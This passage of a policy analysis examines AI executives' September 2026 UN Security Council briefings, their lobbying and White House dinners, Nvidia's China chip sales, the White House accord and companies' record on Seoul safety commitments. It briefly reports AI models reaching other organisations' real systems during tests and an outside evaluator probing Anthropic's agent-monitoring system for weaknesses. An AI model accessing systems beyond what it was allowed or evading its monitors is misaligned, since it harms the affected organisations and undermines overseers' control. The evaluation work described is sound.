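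Reports of the meeting describe only speeches, so it appears to have ended without a resolution or an agreed statement. Consensus on a presidential statement was never likely, because Kratsios and Fu probably would not have accepted the same wording on global rules.

It is also hard to find a government that changed its mind. Kratsios repeated what Trump had told the General Assembly the day before. Britain had held the first AI summit, so Miliband needed little persuading. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced later that week matched one of the briefers' requests, but Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that the two governments had already been discussing such a system. In the Council, at least, the executives supported governments that already agreed with them and did not steer those that disagreed.

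### Who briefed the Council before

The French session was the Council's fourth formal meeting on AI, though Zhang calls it the second. The choice of briefers has varied a lot between meetings.

| Meeting | Chair | From companies | Other briefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | United Kingdom | Jack Clark, Anthropic | António Guterres; Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| December 2024 | United States | Yann LeCun, Meta | Guterres; Fei-Fei Li, Stanford University |
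| September 2025 | South Korea | None | Guterres; Bengio; Yejin Choi, Stanford University |
| September 2026 | France | Altman; Amodei; Delangue | Bengio |

The first meeting looked the most balanced, with one American company, one Chinese scientist and the UN's own head. Clark used it to argue that governments should not leave AI development to private companies and needed to be able to test systems themselves. Amodei made a more detailed version of the same request in 2026. Anthropic's consistency may reflect an unusually stable view of the problem, or interests that have not changed much.

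An audience cannot always tell who represents a company. Before the American meeting in 2024, the United Nations said that it expected "one or more civil society representatives" to brief alongside Guterres. In the chamber, Britain's ambassador thanked LeCun and Li as professors (Kariuki, in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*). LeCun was a professor at New York University, but he was also Meta's chief AI scientist, and he argued for free, open-source models like those Meta was then releasing. Li had co-founded an AI company earlier that year. Both were well qualified to speak. But Crawford and Sobel's minister can discount advice only if she knows about the bias, so the Council would do well to ask briefers to declare their financial interests before they start, which Rule 39 does not require.

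### Would a ban on AI-made biological weapons add anything?

Amodei's proposed ban was the most concrete request for new international rules. He chose it as something every country could support, and they could do so easily because nearly all of them have already supported it.

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has more than 185 member countries. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents that have no peaceful justification, "whatever their origin or method of production". The ban covers a germ that an AI system helped to design in the same way as one from an ordinary laboratory. Members must also prevent anyone on their territory from doing these things.

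Resolution 1540, which the Security Council adopted in 2004, requires every UN member to pass and enforce laws against terrorists and other non-state groups making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and against people who help or finance them. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution binds even countries outside the Convention. Every government therefore already has to punish a terrorist who uses a chatbot to make a biological weapon.

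A simple ban would therefore repeat existing law without fixing the gap in enforcement. The Convention has no inspectors, because talks on a system of checks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. The committee that oversees resolution 1540 mostly reviews what governments report about their own laws.

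Existing law also barely covers a developer whose model helps a terrorist without the developer's knowledge. A useful agreement would specify what governments must require of developers. For example, developers might have to test each model for dangerous biological knowledge before release, and withhold or restrict it if the results were bad enough. Amodei's other requests, for verification and common tests, are much closer to this than the ban is.

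Such duties would burden some developers more than others. Anthropic runs its models on computers that it controls or rents, so it can block a suspicious question and close the user's account. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither once people have downloaded it. Strict rules on biological misuse would therefore be harder on open-weight developers, many of them Chinese, and on Hugging Face, which distributes their work. The rules could still be right, since a weapon that spreads from person to person is among the worst things anyone could make with AI. But a government that hears the proposal only from Anthropic might not consider who would bear the burden.

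Biology may still be the easiest area in which to start an international agreement on AI. In September 2025 Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. His government would find it easier to accept an agreement within that treaty, which the United States has belonged to for half a century, than the global regulator that Kratsios rejected.

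### What the companies did outside the chamber

Another way to judge a briefer is to compare the requests with the company's behaviour when a rule is close to becoming law.

OpenAI has been inconsistent about regulation. In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee that government should license the most powerful models. A month later, Billy Perrigo reported in TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) that the company had pressed European officials for lighter treatment under their AI law. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes. In May 2025 Altman told senators that it would be "disastrous" to make companies get government approval before releasing a model, which is roughly what the licensing he had proposed in 2023 would do. In September 2026, two weeks before the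 Council met, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. The company may have changed its mind again because of the summer's incidents. Its support will be more credible if it continues once there is a bill to vote on.

Anthropic's actions have matched its public statements more closely, but it has also tried to soften rules. It asked California to remove the part of SB 1047 that would have let the state act before any harm had occurred. After the bill was amended, Anthropic told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder California law, SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

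Altman asked the Council for accurate and rapid reporting on the same day that Albanese complained about OpenAI's 54-day delay. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached other organisations' real systems during tests. It disclosed the first three on 30 July 2026, although they dated back as far as April, according to Anadolu Agency. Other governments might have heard sooner through the secure channels and notification systems that the two men requested, depending on when the reporting deadline started. A deadline that ran from the day a company noticed an incident would not help if the company was slow to notice it. Delangue's proposal is stricter in this respect, because outsiders with the agents' full records could look for incidents themselves.

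**Slowing down.** Amodei made his September appeal to slow down in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, eleven days before he briefed the Council. He wrote that AI systems were starting to take part in improving AI across the industry, and he proposed three steps:

1. Companies let outside evaluators work inside them.
2. The industry coordinates the pace of its progress.
3. Governments cooperate across the world.

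Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

The second step is the expensive one, and it was not among the three areas of cooperation that Amodei proposed to the Council, according to Xinhua. He told members that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary, but that the risks were too large for any one company to manage. This is a fair description of a race, since a company that stops alone may lose its place to a less careful one. Companies that agree to slow down together may also break competition law, so they would probably need governments to permit it. The Security Council has no say over competition law, which may be why he left the subject out.

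Bengio did not accept that the companies were trapped. "They've told us they would slow down if they could," he told the Council. "They can." Altman unintentionally gave him some support by saying that OpenAI had already slowed its development on its own for safety reasons. In August the company had paused part of its training for two weeks. This shows that a company can stop briefly without ruin, but it is much weaker evidence that one could stop for a year while its rivals carried on.

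The embedded evaluators could do more than anything else in the essay to change how governments learn about AI. They would see models before release and would not depend on sales, so a Council president could invite them to brief instead of a chief executive, or straight after one. But the companies would admit them voluntarily and could presumably ask them to leave. Their evidence would be most useful if they could report a danger to governments without the company's permission.

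## Whether dinners and state visits give executives influence over policy

Sam Altman briefed the Security Council on 23 September 2026 and attended President Trump's state dinner for President Xi at the White House the next evening. Private conversations over dinner may matter more than speeches, but they leave much less evidence.

### The dinner for Xi Jinping

The guest list had more than 130 names. Lowenkron and Sullivan, writing for Bloomberg, counted only 19 from the Chinese delegation, none of them a business figure. According to Mint, four American executives sat with the two presidents: Elon Musk, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Tim Cook of Apple, and Lisa Su of AMD, which also designs AI chips. All four have a lot of business at stake in China, but only Musk runs a company that builds frontier AI.

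Most of the other American developers had someone elsewhere in the room. The White House guest list, which The Irish Times reprinted from The New York Times, includes Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai and Sergey Brin of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

Nobody from Anthropic was on the dinner's guest list, including Dario Amodei, who had called for a slowdown twelve days earlier. ABC Color's *Musk, Altman y los gigantes de la IA, en la cena* (2026), a Paraguayan newspaper report, says there was no public confirmation that the White House had left him out on purpose.

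No Chinese developer attended the dinner either. Several Chinese executives had come to Washington just before the summit, separately from Xi, but it was unclear whether they were invited to the dinner, according to The Straits Times' *Tech titans mingle with Trump and Xi at state dinner* (2026). An invitation might have been awkward, since some of China's largest internet companies are on American sanctions lists for their ties to the Chinese army. Jeff Yass, an American investor in ByteDance, was the guest list's closest link to a Chinese AI company.

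The Irish Times reported that Trump's speech at the dinner did not mention AI. He toasted his friendship with Xi and invited guests to walk through the building site of his new White House ballroom. The two presidents had discussed AI earlier that day, according to *Trump's state dinner for Xi features sea bass* (Weissert, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described the American proposal for an incident channel four days before the dinner, so the channel that the two governments announced that week did not originate there.

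Musk and Cook were among the technology executives at the banquet Xi had held for Trump in Beijing in May, Weissert reports. But only relatives and officials from the two governments sat at Trump's table there, according to Lowenkron and Sullivan. Musk and Cook's move to the presidents' table in Washington does not necessarily mean they had gained influence since then, because Trump likes to show off American business leaders, while the Chinese hosts put officials next to their guest.

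### What would count as evidence

A seat near a president is weak evidence of influence, because presidents tend to invite people they already agree with. Stronger evidence would include a record of what the executive asked for before officials made up their minds, and a government decision that matches the request and has no better explanation.

Ruling out other explanations is usually the hardest part of showing that a dinner or state visit influenced policy. Governments often do what a company wants for reasons of their own, and a clever executive will ask for something that is about to happen anyway.

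This standard is demanding and will miss some real influence. An executive can make a request that nobody writes down, or talk an official out of a rule before anyone else has heard of it. If a case falls short, the influence is unproven but may still have occurred.

### Nvidia's chips for China

The H200 is a powerful Nvidia processor for AI, though not the company's best. On 8 December 2025 Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell it to "approved customers" in China, Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia would have to pay a 25 per cent surcharge, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). The main events before the decision are well dated:

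| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The White House restricts sales of a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, to China |
| July | Huang meets Trump, and Nvidia announces that it will resume H20 sales |
| 4 September | Trump hosts technology executives at a White House dinner, which Huang misses |
| October | The United States and China agree a trade truce in South Korea |
| 19 November | Trump and Huang talk at a Saudi investment forum in Washington |
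| 3 December | Huang meets Trump and discusses export controls |
| 8 December | Trump announces that he will allow H200 sales |

On the day of his December meeting with Trump, Huang told reporters that Nvidia could not sell degraded chips to China and should "offer the most competitive chips we can", according to Fortune (2025). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, later told CNBC that Huang and Trump had discussed the deal at least a dozen times before it was final, the investors' website Stocktwits reports. Huang mainly argued that the United States would keep its lead in AI only if developers everywhere, including in China, built on American technology. He also argued that restrictions only helped Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, according to The Edge Singapore.

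The meeting took place five days before the announcement, but it cannot have put H200 sales on the agenda. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Huang Unsure Whether China Would Accept H200 Chips* (2025) reports that officials had already discussed the sales before Huang arrived on 3 December, and Trump's decision ended weeks of deliberation with his advisers. One of the dozen or so conversations may have put the idea on the agenda.

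A rival explanation is that Trump allowed the sales partly to protect the October truce with China, which Transport Topics' *Nvidia Wins Approval to Sell H200 Chips to China* describes as fragile. Earlier in the year, China had restricted exports of rare earths, which are metals that many industries need, and some American factories had to stop work. It was doubtful that China wanted the chips, which weakens this explanation. When reporters asked whether China would accept them, Huang said, "We have no clue." But Trump may still have thought the gesture worthwhile, and the surcharge gave his government a financial reason to approve the sales.

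It is also unclear whether Huang's access to Trump changed policy on the H20. Nvidia had said that the April restrictions would cost it $5.5 billion, and Huang lobbied Trump to reverse them, according to Fortune (2025). In July, Nvidia reported his meeting with Trump and the return of H20 sales in the same blog post. The sequence suggests that the lobbying worked, but Lutnick said at the time that the United States had agreed to the sales as part of a deal over rare-earth magnets.

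Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, suspected that companies were using donations to buy influence. A few days before the H200 announcement, she said she was asking Nvidia and six other companies about their donations to Trump's ballroom, according to the German broadcaster DW. Her question was reasonable, but it does not show that a donation bought the H200 decision.

Huang probably influenced the H200 decision. He repeatedly made a specific request directly to Trump, who made the decision, and got most of what he wanted despite serious opposition. Alex Stapp of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, called the policy a "massive own goal" and said the H200 was six times as powerful as the H20. It is less certain that Trump would have refused if Huang had not lobbied him.

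Huang's success had little to do with dinners. He prefers to meet people one on one, according to sources cited in *Trump Hosts Zuckerberg, Cook, More at White House Dinner* (Crouse, 2025). The dinner for Xi came nine months after the H200 decision, so his seat there was more likely a result of his closeness to Trump than a cause of it. Despite his seat, Nvidia's best chips were still barred from China that evening.

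### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, five days after the state dinner, Trump held a lunch on AI for technology executives and then released a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists what each company is supposed to do:

1. Run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. These cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
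2. Give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and get problems fixed.
3. Work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who makes a separate assessment of the controls.
4. Appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the controls and receive reports from both the internal and the outside reviewers.

Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia, and Trump signed too. Nadella and Jeff Bezos came to the lunch, but Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

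Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It has no penalties or timetable (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*). The companies also do not have to use the same auditor or the same tests (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). A company could therefore choose an undemanding auditor and still comply, though outsiders can at least ask each company who its auditor is.

The idea for the AI industry pledge began at the dinner for Xi, according to Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*. Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, and they discussed concerns over AI regulation, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Zuckerberg then spoke to Huang about principles that the big AI companies could agree on before their next meeting with Trump. He circulated a draft,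 and Huang helped win support for it.

The sources are anonymous. Stan reports that Semafor, which published Gold's story, had one main source and two who confirmed the account, and that Politico had five. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico. Without Zuckerberg's draft, it is impossible to tell how much the officials changed.

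On this evidence, Zuckerberg wrote much of the accord that the president signed less than a week later. That is strong evidence that he influenced the wording, but much weaker evidence that he changed the policy. Trump's June executive order already relied on voluntary cooperation. Schwartz and Palazzolo report in *White House to Host AI Companies on Tuesday to Review AI Framework* that company staff were due at the White House in August to review a finished framework for voluntary oversight. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The dinner probably had more effect on who wrote the accord and how quickly it appeared than on whether Washington would choose self-regulation.

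Zuckerberg did not need the dinner to reach Trump, either. Goldman (2026) reports in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* that Trump had named both him and Huang in March to a White House council that advises on technology. The conversation with Johnson may matter more, because the Speaker has considerable control over which bills the House votes on.

The signatories wrote that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If Congress turns the four steps into law, Zuckerberg will have helped to write the first draft of American AI regulation. He may have had even more influence if Congress decides that the accord makes a law unnecessary, though that would be harder to prove.

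The signatories already disagree about how much is left to do. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". Zuckerberg also called it a start, but David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were already "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Amodei's case also shows how missing a dinner may reduce an executive's influence. At the lunch he sat far from Trump, while Musk and Huang sat on either side of the president, according to The Straits Times' *How seating at Trump’s AI luncheon reveals who has the President’s ear*. The accord includes a weaker version of the outside evaluation he wanted, because the auditors do not have to work inside the companies, and it omits his proposal to coordinate the pace of development. He might have argued for that proposal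 if he had sat next to Johnson instead of Zuckerberg, but Trump would almost certainly have refused.

### What studies of access have found

Two cases cannot show how often access benefits companies. For *All the President's Friends* (2020), Jeffrey Brown and Jiekun Huang matched the Obama White House's visitor logs for 2009 to 2015 with the names of executives at large and medium-sized American companies, and found nearly 2,300 meetings. From ten days before a meeting to forty days after it, the company's shares did about 0.9 per cent better on average than expected from the market's performance. The companies also seem to have won more government contracts and regulatory relief afterwards.

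Good news about a company could explain both the meeting and the rise in its shares. Brown and Huang therefore looked at the 2016 election, which cut off companies' access to the White House at a time they did not choose. In the three days after Trump's unexpected victory, shares in companies with access to Obama's officials returned about 0.8 percentage points less than shares in similar companies without it. This is better evidence, although some of these companies may have lost value because of Trump's expected policies.

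The study applies fairly well to Huang's private meetings with Trump but less well to a banquet for more than 130 people. Share prices also reflect only what investors think access is worth, and investors can be wrong about whether it changed a decision. Repeating the study for Trump's presidencies would be difficult because his White House stopped publishing visitor logs in 2017.

Donations are easier to test with an experiment. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a liberal campaign group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local members who had donated to political campaigns. The group told a random selection of offices that the visitors were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials met about 19 per cent of the groups described as donors and fewer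 than 6 per cent of the others.

Chance decided which offices knew about the donations, and luck is unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the difference probably comes from that knowledge. The result makes Warren's question about the ballroom more pressing, because companies that give money may well get more of a president's time. But the experiment measured who came to the meetings, not whether anyone changed a vote. The donors were also ordinary local people, whereas the head of Nvidia could probably see a president without giving anything.

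An executive who gets a hearing may also persuade officials by knowing a lot about the subject. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen separated expertise from connections by studying lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. They found that these lobbyists' revenue fell by 24 per cent when that senator left office. The lobbyists knew as much as before, so their clients must have been paying partly for the connection.

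Huang knows more about AI chips than almost anyone in government, and he has been close to Trump since the 2024 election. A chip expert who made the same arguments without that relationship would probably not have had a dozen conversations with the president, whether or not the arguments were right.

### The case for informal contact

Governments have a good reason to stay in touch with executives outside formal meetings. Someone who discovers a dangerous flaw in an AI system should not have to wait for the next summit or work out which department is responsible. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns about safety problems at Anthropic to Bessent. His department does not oversee AI testing, but companies trusted him. Dinners may help build this kind of trust, which takes time.

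Informal contact can also keep executives and officials talking when official relations have broken down. In April 2026 the government was fighting Anthropic in court after the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". Amodei still met Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026). The meeting did not prevent the June ban on Anthropic's models, which came eight weeks later.

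Officials need to check warnings that executives give them in private, as they would any others. Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic but also develops its own AI models, so an official would want to know which interest was behind its concerns. The official may not think to ask the company the warning is about, and a company without contacts in government may have nobody to call.

The argument that dinners build trust would apply best to Americans and Chinese, who have the fewest other chances to talk. The September dinner did little for them, because the guest list included no Chinese AI executives who could have met their American rivals, nor any of the Chinese business leaders already in Washington. Xi's officials did meet the heads of several American AI companies, but not the head of Anthropic, which has said the most about the dangers of AI.

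Much of the risk in private contact comes from secrecy, which governments could reduce without ending the contact. Since 2014 the European Commission has disclosed its members' meetings with lobbyists and the subjects discussed. If the White House did the same and released the drafts it received from companies, outsiders could see what Huang asked for before December 2025 and which parts of the accord Zuckerberg wrote.

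## Whether the promises made at summits are kept

Outsiders can check public promises more easily than private conversations. The most detailed promises AI companies have made at a summit are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The companies had until the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, to publish evidence that they were keeping the commitments.

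### What the companies promised in Seoul

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policies, has all eight numbered paragraphs. The parts that outsiders can most easily test are these:

1. *Thresholds.* Each company sets levels of severe risk that it would regard as intolerable, explains how it chose them and gives examples. It should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed one.
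2. *Response.* The company describes in advance what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. If it cannot bring the risk back below that level, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.
3. *Publication.* The company publishes a safety framework that covers all this. It may hold back details that would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information, but it should still share them with trusted bodies such as its home government.
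4. *Deadline.* The framework appears by the Paris summit.

The promise was unusually easy to check because it had a deadline, which the White House accord of September 2026 lacks. But each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. Governments may advise on the thresholds "as appropriate". A company could therefore keep the promise by setting its thresholds so high that no model would reach them for years.

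### Counting the companies that complied

The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, checked the 16 companies when the deadline passed. It found that six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

A company could keep the whole promise and still have a weak framework. The Midas Project (2025) gave its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic, and found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. Ten companies, including Meta and xAI, had missed some part of the promise.

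The result is better if we count only whether a company has published a framework. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted 12 published frameworks in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025). Four more companies had joined the original 16 by then, so 12 of 20 had published one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names the six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The other two fell in between, as IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

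The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the newest count and covers fewer companies. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. It grades nine developers, seven of which had signed the Seoul commitments. Five of those seven had published a framework. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not, nearly 16 months after the deadline.

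| Count | Test | Companies that passed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project, February 2025 | Met every part of the promise | 6 of 16 | 37.5% |
| The Midas Project, February 2025 | Met at least some of it | 10 of 16 | 62.5% |
| METR, December 2025, original signatories | Published a framework | 10 of 16 | 62.5% |
| METR, December 2025, all signatories | Published a framework | 12 of 20 | 60% |
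| METR, December 2025, with IBM and Samsung | Published something relevant | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| Future of Life Institute, June 2026 | Published a framework | 5 of 7 | 71% |

The later signatories lower the rate slightly because only two of the four, Magic and Nvidia, had published frameworks. It would be unfair to call them overdue in February 2025, since the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added new names only three days before the Paris summit. Nvidia published its framework afterwards, since an earlier METR list of 11 frameworks did not include it. The 71 per cent figure overstates the signatories' record as a group because the Future of Life Institute looked mainly at the best-known developers.

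### What the frameworks contain

METR also recorded which elements each of the 12 frameworks included.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Share of all 20 signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 | 45% |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | 45% |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | 40% |
| Some form of oversight | 12 | 60% |

Only six companies, 30 per cent of the signatories, had all of the first three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The other frameworks do not necessarily break the Seoul promise on thresholds, because companies could define thresholds by something other than a model's abilities, such as an estimate of risk. But a company with no conditions for halting has barely explained what it would do if a threshold were crossed.

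Even where the conditions exist, it is often unclear who would apply them. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, seven academics and campaigners, noted that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. xAI had no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment. Anthropic and Meta told the institute that, by their own assessment, they had put most of their frameworks into practice.

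*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 frameworks and found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would score 54 per cent, three times the median, which is therefore about 18 per cent. The compliance rates above therefore mostly measure whether companies published a framework. Nobody outside the companies can produce a similar figure for how often they followed it.

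### Anthropic's promise to pause

One promise, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, has a long enough history to follow. Anthropic published it in September 2023, eight months before Seoul, and it was the first framework of this kind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind.

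Anthropic revised its safety policy three times between October 2024 and May 2025, according to METR's *Published company policies*. A change to the original policy caused a dispute when the company released Claude 4 Opus. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that Anthropic might have abandoned an early promise about ASL-4, one of its levels of safeguards. Anthropic had disclosed the change, but readers had to open a marked-up PDF to find it.

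The change of 24 February 2026 was much larger, and Anthropic announced it. The company told Business Insider that it would no longer keep its commitment to pause training or delay new models when they outpaced its safety measures. According to Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

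Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces the old promise with a safety roadmap, regular risk reports, outside review of those reports and recommendations for the whole industry. It also has an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors, which remained in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026).

Anthropic's defenders can say that pausing alone would not make the world safer if less careful companies carried on, and that nobody should have been surprised. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the policy had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. But the employee concedes that people could easily have got the impression of a firmer promise.

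Critics found this unconvincing. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every developer's safety promises worthless. That goes too far, but a promise to pause is useful mainly when a company has strong reasons not to pause. Competition was the most obvious such reason, and Anthropic could foresee it in 2023.

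The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Including Anthropic, four of the six companies whose frameworks had all three elements in December have done so.

The new policy has brought in more outside scrutiny. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking the company's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Outsiders now learn more about how Anthropic handles risk, but the company no longer promises to stop if the risk is too high.

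### Whether the Seoul text allowed the change

The Seoul signatories kept the right to change their approaches, "given the evolving state of the science", as long as they published their reasons. This right covers the approaches in all eight numbered paragraphs, including the fourth, which contains the promise not to develop a model whose risks are intolerable. Read literally, the text allows a company to drop even that promise if it explains why, and Anthropic did give its reasons.

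A narrower reading of the Seoul text is more persuasive. The signatories could change how they reached the three agreed outcomes, but they still had to reach them, including the first, which is to manage risks effectively. The text also gives scientific progress as the reason for flexibility, whereas Anthropic's reasons were competition and the absence of regulation. It has no exception for what rivals do. On this reading, the company followed the right procedure for a change that the text does not provide for.

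Anthropic would break the promise if it developed a model that it judged to be above its own threshold for intolerable risk. But thresholds may take account of "other relevant risk factors", so a company could arguably define intolerable risk by comparison with models that its rivals have already released. It could then keep racing them without ever exceeding its threshold.

The governments that announced the commitments could have closed this gap by asking for thresholds that did not depend on competitors. They had also promised to work on thresholds themselves. In Seoul, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for frontier AI, including for AI help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The Paris summit ended without any shared thresholds. On this point the governments did worse than the companies,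 most of which had at least published something.

### Testing before release

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, a group of governments and leading AI companies agreed that governments should help test the next generation of models before and after release. China attended the summit but did not join this agreement. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, presented the agreement as an end to companies "marking their own homework".

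Companies were slow to give governments early access to their models. In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given Britain's new testing institute anything close to access before release. Access improved that autumn, when the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before their release, and published the findings. The American government has since signed agreements with three more developers.

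The companies have partly kept their promise to let governments test frontier models. The promise probably changed what they did, because governments had no access of this kind before 2023. But the tests give governments information but no power to stop a release, and they don't cover developers outside the agreement. For example, the American institute could examine models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek only after anyone could download them.

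Testing before release may also come too late. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work on one model only "after some period of broad internal use". A model can do damage during that period, as Anthropic's models did when they reached other organisations' real systems during tests. A better promise would apply from a model's first wide use inside the company.

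### Reports to the G7 and commitments in New Delhi

The G7 began its Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, under Japan's presidency, and agreed on a code of conduct for developers that October. In February 2025 it added a reporting framework, under which companies answer a long questionnaire on seven subjects, including how they assess risks and manage incidents. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers in full.

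The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had filed substantive reports, while Meta, xAI and Mistral had not. All six are based in G7 countries. The other three developers in the index are Chinese, and it would be unreasonable to expect them to report to the G7, which does not include China.

Standard questions make companies easier to compare than 12 frameworks with 12 different structures do. But the companies supply the answers themselves, and a company that ignores the questionnaire loses very little. The G7 updated the framework in May 2026, only a few weeks before the institute stopped collecting evidence, so the institute's figures cannot show whether the new version will attract the companies that have not taken part.

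The New Delhi commitments, to share usage data and test in more languages, are less demanding but useful. An employment ministry could use the data to see which jobs are changing, and better tests might have caught the dangerous Tigrinya translation that the UN's Scientific Panel reported.

The promise on usage data probably changed little at the largest companies. Anthropic had published regular data on how people use Claude since February 2025, and OpenAI had released a large study of ChatGPT's users that September. The promise on languages is harder to judge, because almost any new test in another language would count as progress.

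After the New Delhi summit, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies together with academics and campaigners, promised in *Building Momentum* to track commitments from all the summits before the next one, in Geneva in 2027. It could make the New Delhi promises easier to test by stating now what would count as keeping them.

### Safety institutes and a scientific report

Two products of the summits have outlasted the governments that launched them. The first is the national safety institutes, government bodies that test AI models. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the Bletchley Park summit. In Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to create a network of such institutes, according to the law firm Freshfields.

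Both founding institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. In February, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on crime and national security and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. In June, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He also gave the centre the job of resisting foreign rules that he considered burdensome for American companies.

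The institutes' new names signalled a change in priorities, but they still test AI models for dangerous abilities. Cyberattacks and biological weapons are security problems as much as safety problems. The American centre has signed agreements with more developers since it was renamed than it had before. Because the institutes have staff, budgets and working relationships with companies, they are harder to drop than a promise in a declaration.

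It is less certain that the summits created the institutes. Britain's grew out of a taskforce that the government had set up months before the Bletchley Park summit, and the United States was already preparing its own AI policy. Velasco and colleagues nevertheless count the institutes among the summits' early achievements. Bletchley gave both governments a deadline for announcing something, and the network of institutes was a direct result of the Seoul summit.

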